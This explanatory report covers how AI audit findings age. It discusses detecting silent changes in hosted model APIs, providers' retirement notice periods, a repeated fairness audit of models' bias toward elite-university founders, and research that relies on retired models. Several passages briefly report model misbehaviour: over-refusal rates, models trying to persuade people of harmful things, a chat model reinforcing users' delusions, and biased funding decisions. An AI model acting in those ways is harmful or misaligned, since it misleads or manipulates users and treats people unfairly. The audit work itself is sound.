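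Gao and colleagues tried this on open-weight models that they had altered themselves. They quantised some, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save money, and made others watermark their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected every swap of one model for another except some between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four.

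Researchers tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, comparing each with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven gave detectably different answers. Each test cost a dollar or less. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the outputs.

A closed model has no published weights, so the auditor has to use a sample collected from the same API before the change as the reference, ideally with several answers per prompt. The lack of weights also rules out the Rank-based Uniformity Test, a related method that *DiFR* (2025) describes. That test needs only one answer per prompt from the API, but it compares that answer with about 100 from a copy of the model on the auditor's own machine.

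Token probabilities let an auditor detect a change with far fewer requests. Suppose a refusal always starts with the same token, and the probability of that token rises from 10% to 15%. An auditor who sees only the text needs hundreds of answers to notice. If the API reports the natural logarithm of the probability, the figure moves from −2.30 to −1.90, and a handful of requests may be enough, because such figures usually vary little between identical requests.

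In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a monitoring method. They repeatedly request a single token of output and test whether the average log probabilities have changed. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. OpenAI still lists an option to return the probabilities of up to 20 candidates for each token, but warns that support for its settings varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models.

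*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for detecting changes in APIs that return only text. The method examines only the first token of each answer, which keeps the cost down. The researchers' tests included live commercial APIs and models they had deliberately altered. The method assumes that the user can set the temperature, an option that Anthropic has begun to withdraw.

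All these tests can detect changes that are irrelevant to the audit. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between pairs of providers correlated only moderately with the difference in their scores on a set of programming problems. A model's wording can shift noticeably while its refusal rate stays at 12%. An auditor who detects a change still has to rerun the original audit to learn whether the finding holds.

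### Weights or serving setup?

If a test shows that a pinned snapshot now answers differently, the provider may have changed the serving setup or put different weights behind the same name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* aims to detect changes including both fine-tuning, which alters the weights, and a new system prompt, which doesn't.

The size of a change in a model's output is a poor guide to what the provider changed. By Gao and colleagues' measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's published weights as Llama 3 8B is from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider can therefore distort a model about as much as replacing it with another company's model would. By contrast, a single step of fine-tuning changes the weights but hardly affects the text.

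Facchini found this problem in several models. One of them, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, gave a different pattern of results after a year under the same name. Facchini claims only that the answers changed, since the cause can't be determined from the outputs alone. Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster. Its gap in favour of elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, with identical prompts and settings. Calls in the second test also started going through about ten times faster after the first fifth of the run, which might point to a difference in serving. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID stay constant, but an outsider can't check this from the answers.

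Auditors can sometimes narrow down the cause. If the extra refusals all carry the field that marks a classifier's decision, the classifier probably caused them. Auditors can also test the same snapshot through more than one company, because a change that appears on only one platform probably comes from the serving setup there. The bugs of 2025, for example, affected Anthropic's own API much more than Amazon's or Google's platforms. If every platform changes at once, the auditor needs the provider's records or cryptographic proof of which weights ran.

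## How long does a tested version stay available?

Pinning a snapshot works only until the provider retires it, which for most commercial models happens one to two years after release. Providers usually announce the date in advance, but the notice can range from a day to six months.

### Notice periods

During the notice period, auditors can still rerun their own tests and critics can check other people's. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, meaning those no longer labelled as previews. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* sets the same minimum. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Together AI, which hosts other companies' open-weight models, gives two or three weeks. Google tells users of its Gemini API only that they will get "advance notice".

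All these promises are in documentation, which the companies can edit at any time. The contracts are vaguer. Facchini read the public terms in October 2026 and found none that guaranteed notice before a particular model changed or disappeared.

| Company | Stated notice | What the contract says, according to Facchini | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | OpenAI may update its services; customers may leave if it materially reduces functionality | Less if safety or compliance requires it; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; about 2 weeks for previews |
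| Anthropic | 60 days | Termination without cause on 30 days' notice | Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude set their own dates |
| Google (Gemini API) | No minimum | Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability | 2 weeks for previews |
| Mistral | 6 months | "Reasonable" notice before discontinuation, with no number of days | 1 month for experimental, preview and third-party models |
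| Together AI | 2 or 3 weeks | No guarantee of stability without a separate order form | 3 days before a redirect to an upgraded version; under 24 hours for previews |

Large customers may get better terms. Together AI's reference to an order form suggests that a customer can negotiate a guarantee. Facchini's study of public documents would not have covered such private agreements.

When OpenAI and Anthropic announce a model's retirement, they email the customers who are using it. An auditor who finished testing months earlier may not get the email, and someone who has only read the audit won't. Both have to keep checking the provider's deprecation page. For OpenAI's models, they can also automate the check, because each entry in the API's list of models can include a shutdown date.

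### Three months instead of six

Facchini sorted 43 passages from the six companies' documents into seven categories, such as notice periods, contract terms and dated retirements. Facchini could compare a company's stated notice with the notice it actually gave in only two cases, and in both the company gave three months instead of the stated six. One was OpenAI's October 2026 notice for `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. The other was Mistral's retirement of `mistral-large-2411`, which it announced on 27 February 2026 and carried out on 31 May.

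Two cases are too few to show how often companies break their promises, and both come from the few models that Facchini happened to audit. On OpenAI's full list, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini also got three months, on the same dates as GPT-4.1, but the GPT-5 models, o3 and GPT-5.1 got the full six months.

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance concerns require it. OpenAI hasn't given a reason for the October retirements, so outsiders can't tell whether it relied on this exception or didn't follow its policy.

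The Mistral case has a different weakness. Facchini read Mistral's policy eight months after the retirement notice, so the six-month promise may have been made after the notice. It matters little here that Facchini worked alone, since anyone can check the dates.

More recent Mistral retirements have been much faster. On 29 September 2026 Mistral deprecated Leanstral 1.5, an experimental model, and OCR 4.0, which reads text from documents, and scheduled both to retire the next day. Under its current policy, even experimental models are supposed to get a month.

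Google sets no minimum notice period for shutting down a model. On 15 June 2026 it announced that it would shut down three of its Veo video models on 30 June.

### Lifespans

The periods in these examples run from the date in a model's name, or from its release if the name has no date, until requests stop reaching it. Some names carry a date a few weeks before the public release, so customers had those models for slightly less time than the table shows.

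| Model | Start | Retirement | Lifespan (days) | Notice (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 891 | 92 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 640 | 92 |
| `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 504 | 182 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 | 183 |
| `claude-3-opus-20240229` | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 676 | 189 |
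| `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 447 | 60 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| `claude-opus-4-20250514` | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 397 | 62 |
| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 | 29 |
| `gemini-2.0-flash-001` | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 481 | 103 |
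| `gemini-4-argon` | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 63 | 14 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 | 0 |

A model's age is a poor guide to when it will be retired. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5 a month before this GPT-4o snapshot, which is a year older. The two shortest-lived models in the table are from 2026, and both were generally available. At the other extreme, OpenAI kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 online for just over three years.

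A list of retired models makes lifespans look shorter than they are because it leaves out models that are still running. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was still active in December 2026, although Anthropic had reserved the right to retire it from 15 October.

Anthropic lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, generally a year after its release. Its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, should stay available until at least 9 November 2027. Anthropic's notice periods have shortened from about six months for Claude 3 Opus in 2025 to between 60 and 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026.

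### Time to publish and reply

Sending the prompts for an audit usually takes much less time than designing the test, analysing the answers and publishing the result. In October 2026, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to Claude Fable 5.1 in 66 minutes.

Facchini first tested four models on 14 September 2025, and the paper is dated November 2026. By then, three of the four were no longer available where Facchini had tested them. Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service on 14 May, Mistral Large 2411 became unavailable on 31 May, and Gemini 2.0 Flash became unavailable on 1 June. Only GPT-4.1 was still available, and anyone who wants to dispute the paper's findings about it with new tests has until 14 January 2027. The study took this long partly because Facchini wanted to see what had changed after a year.

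An ordinary audit can run into the same trouble. Suppose an auditor starts work three months after the date in a model's name, spends three months on testing and writing, and then waits nine months for peer review. The paper appears 15 months after the model:

- For GPT-5, that is 7 November 2026, which leaves critics five weeks to run their own tests.
- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 17 September 2026, the day before Google limited the model to people who had already used it.
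- For Claude Opus 4, it is 14 August 2026, two months after Anthropic retired the model.

If the auditor posted the paper online before peer review, critics would have ten months with GPT-5 and seven with Claude Opus 4.

### Why providers retire models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives cost as the main reason for retiring models, arguing that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A server has to hold a model's weights in memory to answer requests, so chips set aside for an old model can't serve a new one, even when few people use the old one.

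Other companies' behaviour fits this explanation. When Google restricted access to the Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026, it said it needed to maintain capacity for existing users and new applications. A new release often starts the retirement process for an older model. Mistral announces a deprecation as soon as a replacement is available, and Google sets a retirement date for a model on its cloud platform once the next stable version is out.

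By December 2026 Anthropic's deprecation page listed 18 model names still in service and 20 retired models. If each name costs about the same to keep online, bringing all 20 back permanently would roughly double Anthropic's cost of keeping models online. This estimate is rough because models differ in size and some names share the same weights, but it supports Anthropic's case for not keeping every old model publicly available.

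Researchers, however, rarely need a model to run all year. The cost of hardware depends on how many models are online and for how long:

hardware cost = number of models × hours online × cost per hour

Keeping 20 retired models online all year takes 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 model-hours. Keeping each one online for one day a month takes 20 × 12 × 24 = 5,760 model-hours, or about 3% as many. A day would be enough to repeat Facchini's 66-minute run even if the provider used so few chips that the model answered ten times more slowly.

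This calculation leaves out the complexity that Anthropic also mentions. Engineers have to keep old weights working as chips and software change, even if a model is opened for only a day, and someone has to decide which researchers get access. This work may be substantial, but Anthropic hasn't published figures for it. Its argument is therefore stronger against permanent public access than against occasional access for researchers.

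Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of ones they need for ongoing and comparative studies. In 2025 it was exploring ways to keep some models publicly available after retirement as the costs came down.

### Paying to keep a model running

After OpenAI shuts down a model, developers may "in some cases" be able to keep using it by buying dedicated capacity, meaning computing power reserved for one customer. OpenAI's deprecation page gives no price or eligibility rules and refers developers to the sales team.

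Companies that host other developers' models have similar offers. Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy* gives customers three months to move off a retiring model or switch to reserved capacity, which lets them keep using it past its end date. Together AI lets customers start a private copy of some models even after it has removed them from its shared service. Customers pay by the minute and can shut the copy down when they finish. Other models require a monthly reservation. Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ* warns that support staff usually can't restore a removed model to the shared service for a single account, such as an auditor's.

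Together AI's service shows that occasional access can work commercially. It is weaker evidence that this would work for closed models. Open-weight models run on widely available software, but a developer may have to maintain its own software to run an old closed model.

The company being audited decides whether to offer paid access, and may charge more than an independent researcher can afford. A private copy may also run on different hardware, without other customers' requests in the same batches and without the public version's safety filters, so a different result could come from the new serving setup.

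### Different dates on different platforms

A model retired on one platform can remain available if another company also serves it. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own API and to several cloud services that it operates, including one on Amazon's cloud and one on Microsoft's. They don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages. Auditors who lose access through Anthropic can therefore check whether those two platforms still offer the model.

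Even Google's own platforms follow different retirement schedules for its models. Its developer API stopped serving `gemini-3.7-flash` on 8 October 2026. On 16 November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed it among the models supported by a new discounted service. The list doesn't prove that the platform was still serving the original weights, but it gave an auditor good reason to try the model there.

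For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the developer API had the later date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's forum, a user noted that Google's cloud documentation listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026, while the developer API documentation listed none. On 1 December, Google confirmed that the model was still available through the developer API, according to Releasebot's copy of Google's release notes.

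Providers can also postpone a retirement. In September 2026 Google Cloud moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October to 15 March 2027. But Google blocks new access on its cloud platform a month before retirement, so a second auditor who has never used the model there has to start before the block.

OpenAI's models have separate retirement rules on Microsoft's cloud. In a 2025 version of its policy, Microsoft set an earliest retirement date at launch, typically a year ahead, and promised at least 60 days' notice for generally available models. OpenAI's six months doesn't automatically apply to a customer who buys the same model from Microsoft.

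Open-weight models give auditors the most alternatives. Google Cloud served DeepSeek-V3.1 until 21 October 2026, five months after Together AI removed it from its shared service. Google retired 15 other open models the same day, after three months' notice, and listed a way for customers to run each of the 16 themselves. Some hosts have also guaranteed a minimum period of support. In early 2025 Scaleway, a French cloud company, promised to support new models for at least eight months after launching them in a region.

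Moving to another platform preserves access to the weights but may change the serving setup. An auditor who expects to switch should run the test on both platforms while both still offer the model, to measure how much the platform affects the result.

### Withdrawal without notice

A government can take a model offline sooner than any retirement policy allows. US export controls made Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Anthropic's 60-day promise covers only retirements, so it did not protect customers from this suspension. No provider can promise to keep serving a model that its government has ordered it to withdraw.

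The suspension is also easy to miss afterwards. In December 2026, Anthropic's deprecation page listed both models as active, with retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027, and its deprecation history had no entry for the suspension. An auditor who finds a gap in old test logs has to look elsewhere for the explanation.

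## Does an audit finding still hold a year later?

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of an automated hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini tested whether a finding about a hosted model lasts that long by running the same fairness audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and again on 18 and 19 October 2026. Only GPT-4.1 of the four original models was still available by the second date, so for the other three, Facchini could only test whether the old finding described a newer model from the same developer.

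### The investment test

Each prompt gave a model the role of an experienced venture capitalist and described a company that was raising money to grow. The company had an AI language tutor, a working prototype and some early users. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Researchers have long tested human employers in a similar way, by sending out job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

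The names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. Each combination of gender and origin had three names, for a total of 36. Facchini had GPT-4o generate the names and did not check whether people read them as intended. The six universities formed three pairs, each with one elite university: Harvard and Utah, Oxford and Sussex, and Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Pairing every name with every university gave 216 founder profiles. Each model evaluated every profile 25 times, which makes 5,400 requests per run.

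In October 2026, six models also evaluated five other pitches, including ones for delivery-routing software and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. This brought the total to 248,400 requests.

The main measure is the elite premium, the extra money that goes to founders from elite universities. The question is how long a measurement of this premium stays accurate. Facchini doesn't claim the premium is unfair, since education isn't a protected attribute and investors might have economic reasons to favour an elite degree.

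### Effect sizes and names

Facchini reports most results as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual amounts vary:

*d* = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

In September 2025, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` gave elite founders €16,950 more on average. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the effect size, *d*, was about 0.47. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect.

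The 5,400 answers make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each name appears in 150 of them. If a model happens to favour Claire Williams, sending that name 150 times will measure the preference very precisely but reveal little about other women with White American names. Facchini therefore groups the answers by name. This name-level test allows for the fact that other names could have given a different result. The easier call-level test treats every answer as independent, so it covers only the variation an auditor would see when sending the same profiles again.

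Facchini looked for changes in nine effects. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. To allow for this, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest *p*-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on.

### The same snapshot after a year

Facchini requested `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` on all three dates. In both September runs, the model chose to invest every time, so only the amounts could differ. The table shows *d* for each effect, comparing origins with White American names and universities' countries with American universities.

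| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
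| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

After a year the model still favoured elite founders, but the premium had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966. The advantage for French names had disappeared. Eight of the nine effects had moved closer to zero.

A joint test of all nine changes at name level gave *p* = 0.005, so changes this large would be rare if the model's behaviour had stayed the same. However, the standard formula used for this test can exaggerate the evidence when there are only 36 names. No single change at name level remained significant after correction for multiple testing, which raised *p* from 0.084 to 0.585 for the elite premium and from 0.015 to 0.131 for French names. Facchini therefore has fairly good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but can't say with confidence which effects did.

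The elite premium may still have changed. The observed drop was 0.10, but even before correction, the name-level test had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least 0.18. A separate test ruled out a change of 0.20 or more.

The five origin effects are also not fully independent, because each is measured against the same six White American names. If the model's only change had been to treat those six founders more favorably, all five effects would have fallen.

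The October run is a benchmark for noise. Over those five weeks, the elite premium moved by only 0.01, and none of the nine effects changed detectably. The premium changed about ten times as much over the year, but this ratio is uncertain because the five-week change has a margin of error of roughly 0.07. For female founders, the model's answers changed as much in five weeks as they had in a year. Facchini repeated the run only once, which isn't enough to estimate how much the results normally vary.

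In an exploratory breakdown, nearly all of the decline came from one pair of universities. The gap between Harvard and Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while the gap between Oxford and Sussex fell only slightly, from €16,986 to €16,524. An auditor who had used only the British pair would have concluded that the finding held.

It is also not certain that this snapshot gave the 2025 answers. The only evidence is the code that requested it, because Facchini's program didn't save the model name returned with each answer and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that September. The prompts were the same both times, since the saved files from the two Septembers are identical byte for byte.

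### From an old model to a newer one

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with a newer one from the same developer:

| Older and newer model | Elite premium (*d*) | Elite premium (€) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
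| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

A prediction in 2025 that the next year's models would favour elite founders would have been right. Facchini ran the language-tutor pitch 16 times on models from five developers, counting repeats and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The elite premium was positive every time, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. It was also positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch tested in October, and statistically clear in 33. The other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

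Predicting the size of the premium would have been much harder. For two of the four pairs, the direction of the change depends on whether the premium is measured in *d* or in euros. Mistral's newer model had more than twice the *d* of the older one but a smaller gap in euros, because the standard deviation of the amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000. For OpenAI, *d* fell slightly while the gap in euros nearly doubled. An audit that reports only one of these measures can mislead anyone who later compares its results with those of a newer model.

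The DeepSeek pair differs most. The older model funded 59% of founders and the newer one 74%. Among funded founders, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the chance of getting any money between founders from elite and less prestigious universities grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A regulator who tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have recorded a large drop in bias and missed the wider gap in who got funded.

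In all four pairs, a joint test showed that the two models differed on the nine effects taken together. After correction for all 36 individual comparisons, DeepSeek's was the only change in the elite premium that remained statistically clear.

Facchini tested both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair. For the other three pairs, he had to compare a 2025 result for the older model with a 2026 result for the newer one. The older model may have drifted before its provider withdrew it, as GPT-4.1 apparently did, so the new model may not account for all of the difference. The study also provides no evidence about `gpt-6-luna`, the successor OpenAI recommends to GPT-4.1 customers.

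A finding can also change in much less than a year. Claude Fable 5.1's premium nearly doubled in five weeks, from about €37,000 to €71,000. Changing the pitch could affect the premium more than waiting a year. For every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium was slightly negative for one pitch, the largest premium across the six pitches was at least 1.6 times the smallest. By comparison, GPT-4.1's premium in September 2025 was about 1.3 times its premium a year later. The pitches ran in a fixed order, so some of the variation between them may be due to when they ran.

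### Does a bias belong to one model or to all of them?

Facchini uses "temporal validity" to mean the period during which an audit result still accurately describes the model provided under the tested name. According to the paper's theory of "evidence anchoring", this period depends on where the measured property resides and who controls changes to the model. Some properties belong to a single version, such as a flaw introduced by one bad update. Others may belong to a whole class of models, for example because developers train them on similar data. Either the organisation that relies on the audit or an outside provider may control changes to the model.

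Facchini experimented on models that a provider controls to study a bias that is a property of the whole class. The theory predicts that the bias will persist when the provider changes or replaces a model, but the audit will still expire because it describes one version on one date. Neither the old evidence nor the model's response will show that the audit has expired. A company that relies on it may then be using evidence about one model to explain the behaviour of another, which it doesn't control. Facchini suggests auditing many models of the class or making the provider more accountable for changes.

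The distinction is useful because it explains how "this model favours elite founders" can stay true while "it gives them €17,000 more" does not. As a scientific theory, it has been tested only weakly so far. Facchini developed it after collecting the first two rounds of data, and so treats them as a consistency check. The only prediction that was made before the relevant data were collected was that the premium would be positive for every pitch, and it failed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

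Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it had to be present across all models, which also made persistence easier to find. In the same experiment, GPT-4.1's preference for French names disappeared within a year. The theory doesn't predict which kind of finding will last, so an auditor would have to test several models to find out.

### Other findings about bias

There is much less evidence from audits of racial and gender bias that a bias persists across models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models screen applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. For each model, they compared 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured applicants with typically Black names.

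In OpenAI's models, the gap in favour of White names became a gap of 0.61 points in favour of Black names with GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5.4 mini had no detectable gap. An auditor who assumed in 2024 that the old finding still applied would have got the direction of the bias wrong. But the study includes only one model from 2023, so it can't establish that the earlier bias was typical of models at the time.

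*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable disparity in the open-weight models it tested, although earlier research found treatment gaps in older models. It warns that the same model families show bias on other tasks, including recruitment.

Newer models aren't always less biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked 12 models to invent 120,000 people and checked how closely traits such as occupation followed demographic lines. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were among the least biased, while GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 were among the most. Biases can also differ between models at the same time. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found that some of its ten models had opposite gender biases in a moral dilemma.

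Training may explain why the elite premium lasted while these biases did not. The hiring study and the pain study both suggest that developers trained the older racial bias out of their models, though neither tested this directly. A preference for Harvard graduates attracts less criticism, so developers may have had little reason to remove it.

### Safety findings across versions

Safety results can change even faster. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, using three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released in March, May and June 2025. In some categories, including physical violence, the June version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones. The researchers credited their own work with part of the improvement. If they are right, an audit's findings can go out of date sooner because developers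 fix the problems it reports.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives more reason to think that findings carry over to later snapshots. It found that refusals and harmful answers varied less within a model family than between families, and concluded that one snapshot is reasonably representative of others with similar safety training. For instance, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6% between two generations of Meta's Llama models. In an unpaired audit with 1,000 prompts per model, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

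*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight models that handle both text and images. Newer GPT and Claude versions refused substantially less than their predecessors, whereas a newer Qwen model refused more. But Claude models had the highest refusal rates in both rounds. An audit's finding that Claude refuses more than its competitors would therefore have survived the update, but its figure for Claude's exact refusal rate would not.

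### Repeated tests under one name

Several other studies repeated a test weeks or months later on a model with the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found one of the largest reversals. In its test, a second AI model spent 20 turns playing a trusting user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. A grader scored the tested model's harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and its helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

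The team compared its October 2025 results with August results from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, `gpt-5-chat-latest` had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October, it showed far more helpful behaviour than harmful. Results for `chatgpt-4o-latest` stayed roughly the same.

Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a change that occurred while the version stayed the same, but both names are aliases for whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had pointed `gpt-5-chat-latest` to a newer snapshot, so the result is weak evidence about whether pinned snapshots change.

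A finding can also stop being true in a chat app while it remains true in the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web, its scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The average through the API was 24.8 both times, so an auditor who tested only the API would have missed the change that most users encountered.

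The most dramatic claim that a pinned snapshot changed rests on weak evidence. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. A measure of the evaluator's influence on the agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper considered a silent model update the only plausible explanation. But *EPC* (2026), which discusses the same measurements, discloses that the requests went through third-party gateways and that nobody had repeated them on OpenAI's own API. A change at one of the gateways may explain the result instead.

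*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports a less extreme case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to moral dilemmas drifted over seven weeks under the same recorded name. Huang also sent models the same prompts again days or weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%, though Luna's average position on the dilemmas barely moved.

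Most earlier studies lack part of this information. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviewed several repeated tests, including the 2023 GPT-4 comparison and the work by Kirgis and colleagues, and found that none stated the smallest change it could reliably detect. When a study without this figure finds no change, readers can't tell whether the model was stable or the test was too coarse. Facchini's paper does give the smallest changes it could reliably detect.

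An audit finding can still hold after the model changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions every day for 29 days. On six of those days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August instead of January, and its responses changed on exactly the same days. The researchers suspect that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Yet the model's scores for presidential actions, the focus of the study, hardly changed.

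## How much published research rests on retired models?

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counts how often biomedical papers relied on a hosted model that was retired before or soon after publication.

### The biomedical count

The team searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for original articles published between January 2022 and March 2026. They used a language model to extract from about 61,000 abstracts the names of existing models that researchers had applied to a biomedical task. After merging different spellings and keeping the 50 most common models, the team had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting each paper once for every model it used. Commercial hosted models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no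 public retirement schedule for individual versions.

In 3,715 of the mentions (42%), the model had already retired when the paper appeared or was due to retire within two years. In 256 of these, it had already retired. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an extreme case: 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after Anthropic had retired it. For models with a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, about a year and a half.

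The 42% is a share of all mentions, including those of open-weight models and unversioned products, which can't meet the definition because they have no retirement date. Of the 6,936 mentions of commercial hosted models, 54% met the definition.

Wolfrath and colleagues also treated GPT-4o, the second most common model with 1,318 mentions, and the much rarer GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut both down on 14 January 2027, so any paper that used them and appeared on or after 14 January 2025 now meets the two-year definition. Counting every mention of the two models would raise the 42% to 58%. Some of the papers came out too early to count, but 72% of all mentions in the study date from 2025 or later, so the corrected figure is probably above 50%.

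Two other choices make the count conservative. The team gave all GPT-4 papers the same retirement date, 23 October 2026, although the March 2023 snapshot had been retired seven months earlier. It also left out papers whose abstracts named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because it couldn't match them to a particular model. Those papers may be the hardest to repeat. The extraction seems fairly reliable. Two people checked 50 papers and found it 96% accurate, and most of the errors were missed mentions.

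The 42% measures how soon models retire after publication, but the study's data also allow a rough estimate of how many are gone today. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two less common OpenAI models account for about 44% of all mentions. OpenAI had scheduled all four for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and they are no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. Another 10% of mentions were of models that had retired before the team did its count. More than half of the mentions therefore seem to involve models that their developers no longer offer in the ordinary way, though a few may still be available on other platforms. After GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December and the two GPT-4o models follow in January, the share will rise to about 72%.

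The count itself will soon be harder to repeat because the team used `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to read the abstracts, and OpenAI is retiring that snapshot in January. The team accessed the model through Microsoft, which sets its own retirement dates.

### Attempts to rerun published studies

A model's retirement matters only if the study could otherwise have been rerun. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tested how often studies could be rerun. Of the 85 papers they collected from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024, 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The team tried to rerun all 18 and succeeded in running five. None of the five fully reproduced, though two partly did.

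The team ran most of the five experiments 30 times, sometimes only in part, and noted the range containing the middle 95% of the results. An original figure counted as a match if it fell within this range.

| What the study tested | Original and new results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | Success with Python programs was 79.9% originally and 46–55% in the reruns | Not reproduced |
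| Summarising code | A new prompting method kept its advantage for Java but lost it for Python and PHP | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 figures matched | Not reproduced |
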